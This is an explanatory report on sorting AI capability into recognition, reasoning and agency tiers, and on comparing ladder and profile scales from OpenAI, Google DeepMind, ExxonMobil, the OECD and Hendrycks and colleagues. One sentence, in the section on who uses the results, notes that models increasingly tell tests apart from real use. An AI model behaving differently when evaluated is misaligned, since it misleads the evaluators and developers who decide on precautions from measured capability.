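# Assessing AI capability in tiers: pattern recognition, reasoning and agency

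## What it means to sort AI capability into recognition, reasoning and agency

A tiered assessment sorts an AI system's capabilities into a few kinds, called tiers, and tests each kind separately. Assessors often use three tiers. Pattern recognition is mapping an input to a label, match or continuation learned from examples. Reasoning is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that each depend on earlier ones. Agency is pursuing a goal over many actions in an environment and adjusting to what happens. Tiers are different from levels, which are steps on a published scale, such as level 3 of 5.

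Sorting AI capability into recognition, reasoning and agency is a convenience. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found no widely accepted taxonomy of AI capabilities. The three tiers are useful because a newcomer can tell them apart and they need visibly different tests.

### One scan, three tiers

A patient has a chest CT scan. A pattern-recognition system marks a small lesion in the right lung because that patch of the image resembles patches that radiologists labelled as lesions in the training examples. Its output is a label and a position.

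Diagnosing the lesion takes more than the image. Suppose the patient smoked for twenty years, recovered from pneumonia six weeks ago, and has an older scan on which the lung is clear. The clear scan means the lesion is new. A new lesion after pneumonia may be leftover inflammation, which shrinks, or a tumour, which does not, and the smoking makes a tumour too likely to dismiss. A second scan in two months is a sensible next step because it should show which explanation is right. This diagnosis belongs to the reasoning tier because each step depends on the one before. Without the older scan, for example, the later steps would not follow.

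Someone then has to make sure the second scan happens. A system with agency books it, writes to the patient, notices afterward that the patient didn't come, learns that the letter went to an old address, books again, compares the new images with the first set, and refers the patient to a surgeon if the lesion has grown. The hard part is pursuing the goal for weeks and fixing whatever goes wrong, since few of these steps are difficult on their own.

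The boundaries between the tiers are blurry. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving car that detects an object, estimates its speed and path, and works out whether a collision is likely. They see no sharp point at which perception ends and reasoning begins. A deeper problem arises in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, where Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) exclude automatic pattern matching from reasoning but rate systems by what they accomplish, regardless of how. These positions are hard to reconcile because a system might reach the right diagnosis by matching the patient to thousands of similar cases, and one correct answer cannot show whether it did. An assessor can only make matching an unlikely explanation, by choosing cases that have few close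 copies in the training data.

### From language model to agent

Most current AI systems use deep learning. A deep network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. In a network for images, the early layers come to respond to edges and the later ones to whole shapes such as faces. A language model is a deep network trained on very large amounts of text. It produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the preceding text, so its basic operation is pattern recognition. Developers then train it further by rewarding useful or correct answers.

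A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out on the way to its answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted every clue to fit. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra text takes computing power each time somebody uses the model, and it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since some chains of thought wander or repeat themselves.

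A model by itself only returns text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. The model names an action, such as opening the hospital's booking page, and the harness carries it out and feeds the result back as new input. This repeats until the task ends. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and model together. The guide also distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

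Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, partly because outsiders often cannot separate its components. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator, and that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search once the system can go online. A result for "the model" is therefore hard to interpret if the harness is not named.

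### Where the division comes from

The three tiers have a close antecedent in *AI and the Future of Skills*, a project of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The project's first volume, published in 2021, includes *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, in which Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described three revolutions under way and a fourth to come. Forbus counted something as a revolution only if people used it widely and benefited from it, which ruled out stunts and laboratory demonstrations.

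Deep learning was the revolution in learning. It had brought face recognition, speech recognition and machine translation into daily use, though a few small patches on a stop sign could make a system read it as a speed limit sign. The revolution in knowledge came from knowledge graphs, which store facts in machine-readable form; Google's held 70 billion facts. For reasoning, Forbus had in mind specialised programs without language models. Amazon's engineers wrote formal descriptions of their computing systems, and a program called a model checker searched the possible sequences of events for bugs, some of which appeared only after more than 30 events. Such programs could reason far more deeply than people, but less broadly and flexibly.

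Forbus saw agency as the revolution still to come. He compared the AI products of the time to pipelines, which people had to build, feed and retune whenever the task changed. He wanted systems more like organisms, able to maintain themselves and choose what to learn. This is stricter than what the agency tier requires. A system that manages one patient's follow-up for two months meets the tier's definition of agency but would fall well short of Forbus's.

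No single test could cover all this, so Forbus called for a battery of tests on learning, knowledge, reasoning and agency. Elliott's closing chapter in the volume, *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, tied the first three to established categories of human ability: general memory and learning, acquired knowledge, and the capacity to reason about new problems. Agency corresponds to combining abilities in a real task. An assessor therefore cannot test only the whole task, because if the hospital's follow-up fails, the cause may be a missed lesion, a bad inference or losing track of the task, and only separate tests can show which.

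Going from four revolutions to three tiers leaves knowledge without its own tier. In a language model, facts are spread through the same weights as everything else, and Forbus noted that they are difficult to inspect there. A system that has no information about a rare fungal infection will misdiagnose it even if its reasoning steps are sound, and the error will look like a failure of reasoning. The recognition tier is also narrower than what Forbus called learning, which included skills and concepts. Forbus conceded that language and vision needed separate assessments.

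Among general-purpose systems, the three capabilities became prominent roughly in the order of the tiers. Deep learning systems for images and speech were everyday products by 2021. Reasoning models improved sharply around the end of 2024, when OpenAI shared early results for its o3 model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) added a late note about a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach. It also noted that many companies were investing in agents. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described reasoning systems as mainstream and agents as increasingly able to do useful work, especially in software.

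AI systems can advance in one tier without mastering the one below. In 2025, leading systems solved olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal standard but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness, and it means that a good result in one tier cannot replace a test of another.

### Scores, tendencies and permissions

A capability is what a system can do across tasks that make the same demand. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The score is evidence about the capability, but sometimes poor evidence. The literature often confuses the two, and *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a theory of capability, traces many failures of AI evaluation to this confusion. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same criticism. Forbus describes some multiple-choice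 tests of reading comprehension on which systems did almost as well without seeing the question, because the wording of the answers gave enough away, so the scores were poor evidence of comprehension. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared 56 benchmarks, found that even safety benchmarks meant to capture the same concept often ranked models quite differently.

AI scores are often compared with a human baseline, the results of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Those conditions can change the comparison. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about 960 images and put the same questions to 20 models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds, they were right 67% of the time and 13 models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81%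 of the time and only 6 models beat them. Seven models were therefore "better than humans" only under the first set of viewing conditions, a detail that benchmark reports almost never give. Of the 101 reports the team examined, 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit. Even 81% is not the upper limit of human ability, since the participants could not zoom in.

The choice of human comparison group also matters. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools. That group suits a claim about general intelligence, but the useful comparison for the hospital is with radiologists working at their own screens with their usual amount of time.

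Capability also differs from propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines as what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased about age or gender, so it keeps producing unfair rotas it could avoid. Similarly, a scan reader may be able to flag an unclear image but still tend to give a firm answer. Capability tests usually measure the best a system can do, so they can miss such tendencies.

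An agent's autonomy is how far it is permitted to operate without its user, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat as a design decision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). An agent that runs unsupervised with only a calculator has much autonomy but little agency. Another may have more agency, with a browser, a code editor and a dozen other tools, but little autonomy because it must stop for approval before each step. Zheng and colleagues propose a review procedure based on this distinction. Reviewers first establish what the system is capable of, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then weigh the possible harm, who is accountable for it and whether anyone can undo the action, and may allow far less autonomy than the limit. A coding agent's changes to a software archive, for example, are easy to reverse, unlike commands to a chemical plant. However, *Defining AI Agents*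 (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

### Who uses the results

Governments want assessments of AI capability to inform decisions about schooling and work. Elliott hoped that regular measurement would give early warning when machines gained abilities they had lacked, and the OECD has since developed indicators that rate AI on separate abilities. Companies need assessments before deployment. ExxonMobil, for example, has to decide how much a particular agent may do alone. Burnell and colleagues caution that tests of general abilities cannot replace a trial in the actual workflow.

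AI developers also commit to particular precautions once a system reaches a set capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks with such commitments in 2025. Underestimating a system's capability is the dangerous error here, and it has become a current concern because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. With claims about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, the risk is instead reading too much into a few high scores. OpenAI's five levels and Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI are both used for such claims.

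The core of the work is much the same in all these settings. Burnell and colleagues give it three stages: test the system on many tasks, collect human baselines on the same tasks, and draw up a profile of strengths and weaknesses. With the choices that come before and the checks that come after, a tiered assessment runs as follows:

1. Name the decision at stake and the exact system, including its harness and tools.
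2. Choose a scale: one level for the whole system, or a capability profile with a separate rating for each ability.
3. Test pattern recognition, reasoning and agency on separate tasks, with a human baseline for each.
4. Read case studies of the system at work, looking for failures that the tests missed.
5. Turn the results into a level or a profile, and state how uncertain it is.
6. Check whether the result carries over to other domains and predicts performance on new tasks.

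## Choosing a scale: ladders that give a whole system one level

A ladder is a scale that gives a whole AI system one level. OpenAI's ladder ranks systems by the kinds of ability they have, and Google DeepMind's ranks them by how well they perform compared with people. A 2026 scheme from ExxonMobil has two ladders, one for what an agent is able to do and one for what the company lets it do.

### OpenAI's five levels

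In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff five levels for tracking its progress toward AI that outperforms people. Axios, in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), listed them from a company document:

1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which help people invent things.
5. Organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation.

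The first three levels loosely match the three tiers. Conversation belongs mostly with pattern recognition, although a good reply often takes some reasoning. Levels 4 and 5 have no matching tier. They describe what a very capable agent, or many of them, might achieve.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* (2024) describes the levels more fully. A reasoner handles basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools, and an agent can act for a user for several days. OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders wrote the levels, regarded them as unfinished, and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for feedback. They placed the company at level 1, close to level 2.

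The levels, as reported, came without a test for reaching any of them. In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its new o1 model was taking the company to the beginning of level 2 (Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024). About two weeks later he told developers that o1 had "clearly" reached level 2 and mentioned its impressive work on Python tasks (transcript in Latent Space, *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)*, 2024). Neither statement included a score or a human comparison group, so an outsider could not have checked it. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, calls ladders of this kind "descriptive, not operational". They typically lack measured thresholds, any allowance for measurement error, and protection against gaming.

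OpenAI also left artificial general intelligence (AGI) off the scale, as Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. It defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which could describe a very good agent or something closer to level 5. Altman guessed that most people would not call a level 3 system AGI, though some might. The levels therefore could not settle whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI when OpenAI launched it in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

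### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's ladder has explicit thresholds. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues (2023) rate a system's performance by comparing it with people, and separately classify the system as narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

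| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults or higher | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile or higher | Grammarly | None |
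| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile or higher | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. From level 2 upward, that group contains only adults who have the relevant skill. English writing, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, who set a much harder standard than the whole population would.

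A general system earns a level by reaching that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were competent at short essays and simple programs but only emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them emerging overall. They recommended that developers publish a system's levels on different tasks as well as its overall level.

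Morris and colleagues left "most" loosely defined and did not propose a specific benchmark, list of tasks or pass mark. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Failing a few tasks that people can typically do is enough, they argued, to deny a system a level, but no finite set of successes can prove it has reached one. They therefore suggested a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. A system that passes the great majority, including the new ones, gets the level for practical purposes.

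"Levels of AGI" rates systems by their potential performance, which users may not get in practice. It puts the image generator DALL-E 2 at the expert level because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But it says DALL-E 2 might be only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

Autonomy has its own scale with six levels. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for small sub-tasks, at level 2 a consultant that contributes when asked, at level 3 an equal collaborator, at level 4 an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and at level 5 a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a chess program that can beat every human may serve only as a training partner, which is level 3. Morris and colleagues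 expected full autonomy to become suitable at around the exceptional level of general AI, and only if the system also consulted a person when it needed to.

In September 2026, *Defining AI Agents* still drew on the scheme to explain how general an agent is. The two companies' numbers are easy to confuse because "agent" is level 3 on OpenAI's ladder and level 5 on Google DeepMind's autonomy scale.

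### Separate ladders for capability and permission

ExxonMobil's framework, by Zheng and colleagues, puts capability on a ladder from C1 to C5 and permission on another from A1 to A5.

| Level | What the agent is able to do (C) | What the organisation lets it do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Handle a small part of a task that a person is doing |
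| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend actions, which people then take |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and finish a task that a person defined | Act under supervision, with approval or a way to undo the action |
| 4 | Turn a goal into an open-ended plan and carry it out | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation | Make decisions alone within policies that people set |

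The capability level sets the highest permission level, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. A statistical model that forecasts sales from past data is C1, but a system that runs this model, examines market sentiment and reasons about what the company knows is C2. Whether a request is C3 or C4 depends on how much of the planning a person has already done. "Analyse this dataset" is a C3 request, but "Build a market analysis report" is C4 because the agent must work out which data to find, which analyses to run and how to present them.

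One of ExxonMobil's agents shows why a company might hold back a C4 system. The agent looks after data from drilling sensors. When somebody asks it to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent sends the request in turn to a specialised agent that locates the gaps, another that reads the logs to find the cause, and a third that starts a job to fill in the missing values. Each specialised agent is C3, but the whole system is C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the work. Zheng and colleagues therefore say that reviewers should rate the complete system.

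ExxonMobil runs this agent at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the same source, introduce unnoticed errors, or waste a lot of computing power. A supervisor therefore monitors the results, approves important actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues consider A2 workable too, with the agent recommending repairs and people running them. The company could move the agent between A2 and A3 as safeguards improve or conditions change, and the agent would remain C4.

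A second ExxonMobil system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is C3 but may only advise, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once a crew has installed it in a well. Both cases come from the company that designed the framework, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how much reviewers' judgments vary between applications. Still, the cases are a good reason to keep the ladders separate, because on a single ladder the data agent would seem to lose ability whenever a manager tightened the rules.

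### Does a higher level include the lower ones?

When a ladder ranks performance on a single task, a system on one rung also meets the standard for every rung below, since anything above the 99th percentile is also above the 50th. People usually assume the same of ladders that rank different abilities, such as OpenAI's or the C levels, but there it depends on how AI systems are built, and there are counterexamples.

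AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, is superhuman at chess. It plans by working through possible moves and replies but cannot hold a conversation, so it has something like level 2 ability without level 1. Levels of AGI easily classifies it as superhuman but narrow. AlphaZero is weaker evidence against the order of the three tiers, because it lacks language rather than pattern recognition. Its planning relies on a neural network that recognises promising positions.

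Simple robots are a better test of whether agency needs reasoning. A basic robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal over thousands of small movements, turns when it hits a chair leg, and returns to its dock when the battery runs low. It follows a few fixed rules and could not solve a word problem. It fits OpenAI's definition of an agent, a system that takes actions, but it could not come close to doing several days of varied work for a user. It fits less well on ExxonMobil's ladders, which would limit it to A1 as a C1 system, even though people happily let it clean an empty house. Zheng and colleagues do say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, which describes the vacuum cleaner better than the limit does.

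Language models have different gaps. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a group of AI systems that included two Gemini 3 models. Language, factual knowledge and social understanding were among the strongest. Planning actions, working out the means to an end, and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. OpenAI's ladder would predict weak planning in systems that have mastered conversation but not the higher levels, but it would not predict weak object permanence, since human infants acquire that long before they can hold a conversation.

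Researchers disagree on the order of the levels. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) sorted the failures of leading models into five levels: tool use at the bottom, then planning, adapting to setbacks, keeping track of the situation, and common-sense reasoning at the top. OpenAI puts reasoning below agency, while this ladder puts a kind of reasoning at the top. A ladder with a single level called "reasoning" cannot distinguish solving a hard problem from guessing what a vague instruction means. The same paper found that abilities overlap and develop in parallel, and that even the best models sometimes make mistakes with basic tools.

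A defender of ladders can reply that they describe the state of the art and were never meant to list each system's abilities. OpenAI's statements support this reading. *AI and intelligence* (Fanatical Futurist, 2024) quotes an OpenAI post saying that the levels would help to "categorize and track AI progress". Altman also said that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly", which is a prediction about what developers will build next. On this view AlphaZero is irrelevant, because the ladder follows the best general-purpose systems as they improve.

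The reply is reasonable, and the order has held up fairly well for systems based on language models, which could converse before they could reason well or work for long without help. The later rungs are harder to separate. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results. Those agents were at level 3, but they were also helping with research, which sounds like level 4. Accepting the reply also means losing what an assessor most needs, because if a ladder describes the progress of the field, knowing that a system is at level 3 doesn't tell a buyer whether it has the abilities of levels 1 and 2, and the buyer still has to test them.

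Another solution is to make the levels cumulative by rule. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches a level only if it meets the threshold in every family of tasks, and keeps meeting it when testers vary the tasks. AlphaZero could not reach a high level through its skill at chess alone. A high level therefore shows broad ability, but a system with a single serious weakness can receive the same low level as one that is poor at everything.

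### Who sets and revises the levels

An assessor who adopts somebody else's ladder also adopts that party's power to change it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared definitions of AGI by asking whether independent people could use them to settle a public claim. Each definition received a low, partial or high rating on five criteria. Levels of AGI did as follows:

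| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can people turn it into a test? | Partial | It describes what a benchmark should be like but does not supply one |
| Does it require breadth? | High | Generality is one of its two main dimensions |
| Is it clear about autonomy? | High | Autonomy has a separate scale |
| Is the standard of comparison precise? | Partial | It names percentiles of skilled adults but leaves details open |
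| Does it keep its meaning over time? | Partial | It has no set procedure for revising levels or benchmarks |

No definition in the comparison was rated high on all five criteria. OpenAI's definition of AGI, the one based on economically valuable work, was rated partial on each. The comparison did not include the five levels from 2024.

In a separate audit, Aguilera Briones examined who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether anybody can appeal, and who may revise it. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote Levels of AGI, and the company has an interest in how its own systems rank. Nobody outside the company is responsible for certifying a level, there is no appeal, and the revision procedure is undisclosed. Aguilera Briones treats these as facts about governance and does not infer that the ratings are biased. One revision has already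 changed the name of level 4, which used to be "Virtuoso". Changing a name is harmless, but the same people could move a threshold. OpenAI's leaders have at least as much control over their five levels, which they said they might adjust.

The power to decide what counts as AGI has had commercial consequences. Under its 2019 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI was initially the one to decide whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies agreed that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI was reached, and that an independent panel would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had been. In April 2026 they changed the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

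The ratings in this comparison call for some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and criteria, did all the scoring, and has not yet tested whether other people would reach the same ratings. The audit is easier to check, since it mostly records who holds which powers.

### When to use a ladder

A ladder is the right choice when the decision has only a few ordered options. The clearest case is permission, where a manager decides whether an agent may advise, act under supervision or act alone, and can give the answer as a single A level. Ladders also suit a developer tracking its own progress over several years, or a briefing for readers who will remember one number. In each case the assessor should name the ladder and its version, and give the evidence for the system's level.

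A single level is a poor basis for choosing a system for a particular job, because it depends on how the assessor combines strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in nine families of tasks and at the 30th percentile in a tenth. The average is 84, which looks close to expert. If nine families out of ten count as "most", Levels of AGI would rate the system as expert. If the rule requires the 50th percentile in every family, the system is not even competent. Chojecki prefers a compromise, the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that one low score lowers the result more than it would lower an average. If the percentiles are replaced with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and the families are weighted equally, the result is about 0.81. A zero in any family would make the result zero.

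This problem is less serious with people. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, so an overall score gives a fair idea of each ability. It also warns that a simple average can overstate general competence when a basic ability is weak. AI systems' abilities are much more uneven, so an assessor cannot infer each ability from the overall level. A hospital that knows only that an agent is at level 3 cannot tell which part of a patient's follow-up the agent would get wrong. For this reason, the OECD's indicators keep the ratings for different abilities separate, as do schemes that rate about ten abilities.

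## Choosing a scale: profiles that rate each ability separately

A capability profile shows serious weaknesses that an average would hide. The OECD, Google DeepMind, and a group of researchers from the Center for AI Safety and other institutions have each published a scheme for making one. All three took their lists of abilities from the study of people, but their rating methods differ. The OECD relies on expert judgement, the Center for AI Safety group uses tests like those psychologists give to people, and Google DeepMind proposes comparing AI systems with a large sample of adults.

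### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, consist of nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do with the ability. At level 1 of the vision scale, for example, a system reads barcodes under fixed conditions. At level 3 it might guide a self-driving car through familiar kinds of road and weather. At level 5 it would see as well as a person in any conditions and learn to recognise new objects.

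The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the nine scales over five years. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed them, some considering whether the set covered enough and others examining a single scale in their own field. Ideally, each scale would have formal tests that both people and AI systems could take. Few such tests exist, so the experts used whatever benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems they could find and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

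The experts had to fill in much more for some abilities than for others. For vision, they examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. About half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills, drawing on the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. For creativity, they had no comprehensive benchmark and worked mostly from examples.

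The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the most advanced systems of November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models had broad knowledge and handled many languages, but their reasoning was unreliable |
| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT had a strong social memory but perceived social cues poorly and had no body or sense of identity |
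| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised logic programs were superhuman at narrow tasks such as logistics planning, but language models were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero found surprising strategies; language models were typically at level 2 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking | 2 | Language models could adjust their approach but were poor at judging what they knew |
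| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models generalised from stored knowledge but did not learn through interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Systems coped with modest changes in lighting and appearance but not with large ones |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms worked well in highly controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots could do predefined tasks but could not reliably handle several steps or work with people |

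These ratings are now two years old. The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. Early that year, the OECD's team was still looking for evidence in the European Commission's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, where it named the update as a priority for 2026. In mid-2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no new ratings. The OECD still called the indicators a beta version in July.

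The problem-solving rating is probably the most outdated. Level 3 includes solving mathematics and science word problems like those in standardised tests for people. The experts judged that language models, including the early reasoning models of late 2024, could not yet do this reliably. The gold-medal olympiad results of 2025 suggest that they now can. Level 3 also requires social and ethical reasoning, so mathematics results alone cannot establish a new rating. An assessor who quotes the old rating should still give its date.

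To earn a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of the capability described there. The experts found a few vision systems with some level 4 abilities, for example, but considered them too unreliable for a level 4 rating. Language models were a borderline case at level 3. They invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along, but the experts put them there because they had most of the other abilities at that level. Elsewhere the OECD says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability. Read literally, that stricter rule would probably have left language models at level 2.

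The nine ratings describe the best AI of any kind for each ability, so the full profile combines a language model, a board-game program, a logic program and several robots. The rating for problem solving is level 2, for example, but the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1. Systems with the same rating can also be very different. ChatGPT and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, were both at level 2 for social interaction, but AIBO has a body and some sense of identity, while ChatGPT is much better at solving social problems. To assess a particular system, one has to compare it with the level descriptions directly.

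Levels also mean different things on different scales. The experts put past achievements at the bottom of each scale and unsolved problems at the top, which is largely why every rating is 2 or 3. So language at level 3 is not necessarily closer to human ability than manipulation at level 2. The scales also differ on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts. The knowledge scale puts the solution at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. Some scales compare AI with average people, while others compare it with experts.

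Separate scales solve a problem that the ladders had with the robot vacuum cleaner. The OECD gives the vacuum cleaner as an example of level 1 robotic intelligence, and its inability to hold a conversation affects only its language rating.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It gives each system a profile and a total score, where 100% means AGI.

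The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. For more than a century, researchers have given people large collections of mental tests and looked for patterns in the results. They mainly use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are quick to spot one kind of hidden shape are usually quick to spot another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as scanning a maze for the way out at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory to some degree.

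Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each one 10 points out of 100:

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, writing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
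| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned routines cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for immediate use | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
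| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each score is the sum of smaller ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In one theory of mind question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the test-taker has to say whether the shopper is likely to know. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback on each move.

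The most striking result is that both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. The tests measure whether a system retains something from an earlier session, such as an address from that morning, the main conflict in a film from last weekend, or a new format for balance sheets. GPT-5 can use such information while it remains in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. In a new conversation, the information is gone unless somebody supplies it again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

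Developers work around the problem with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". One is to put everything relevant, such as a company's entire code, into a very long context window. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it will fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. Another is to let the model search a document collection before it answers, which reduces hallucination but does not give the model a growing memory of its own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people who see only the finished task will credit the system with an ability it lacks.

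A low score can also reflect trouble with particular kinds of input. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could not take in images or sound, so it received no points for visual or auditory processing. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for working memory, but it had full marks for text and lost its points on sound, images and video. A hospital whose follow-up agent works only with written records could safely ignore most of that weakness. Because a single rating for an ability may hide the unevenness that a profile is meant to show, assessors should also publish the scores for its parts.

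Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They wanted to reward breadth, but other weights would be reasonable and would change the total. They also recommend publishing the profile beside the total, since a system could score 90% overall and still have no long-term memory storage. Rules for combining ratings come up again in the later section on GPT-6 Astra's level.

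The scheme specifies tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Graders can rephrase a question or write a similar one, which gives some protection against contamination, the presence of test questions in a system's training data. However, two graders may give the same system different scores. The examples are also specific to English, and the scheme omits physical skills.

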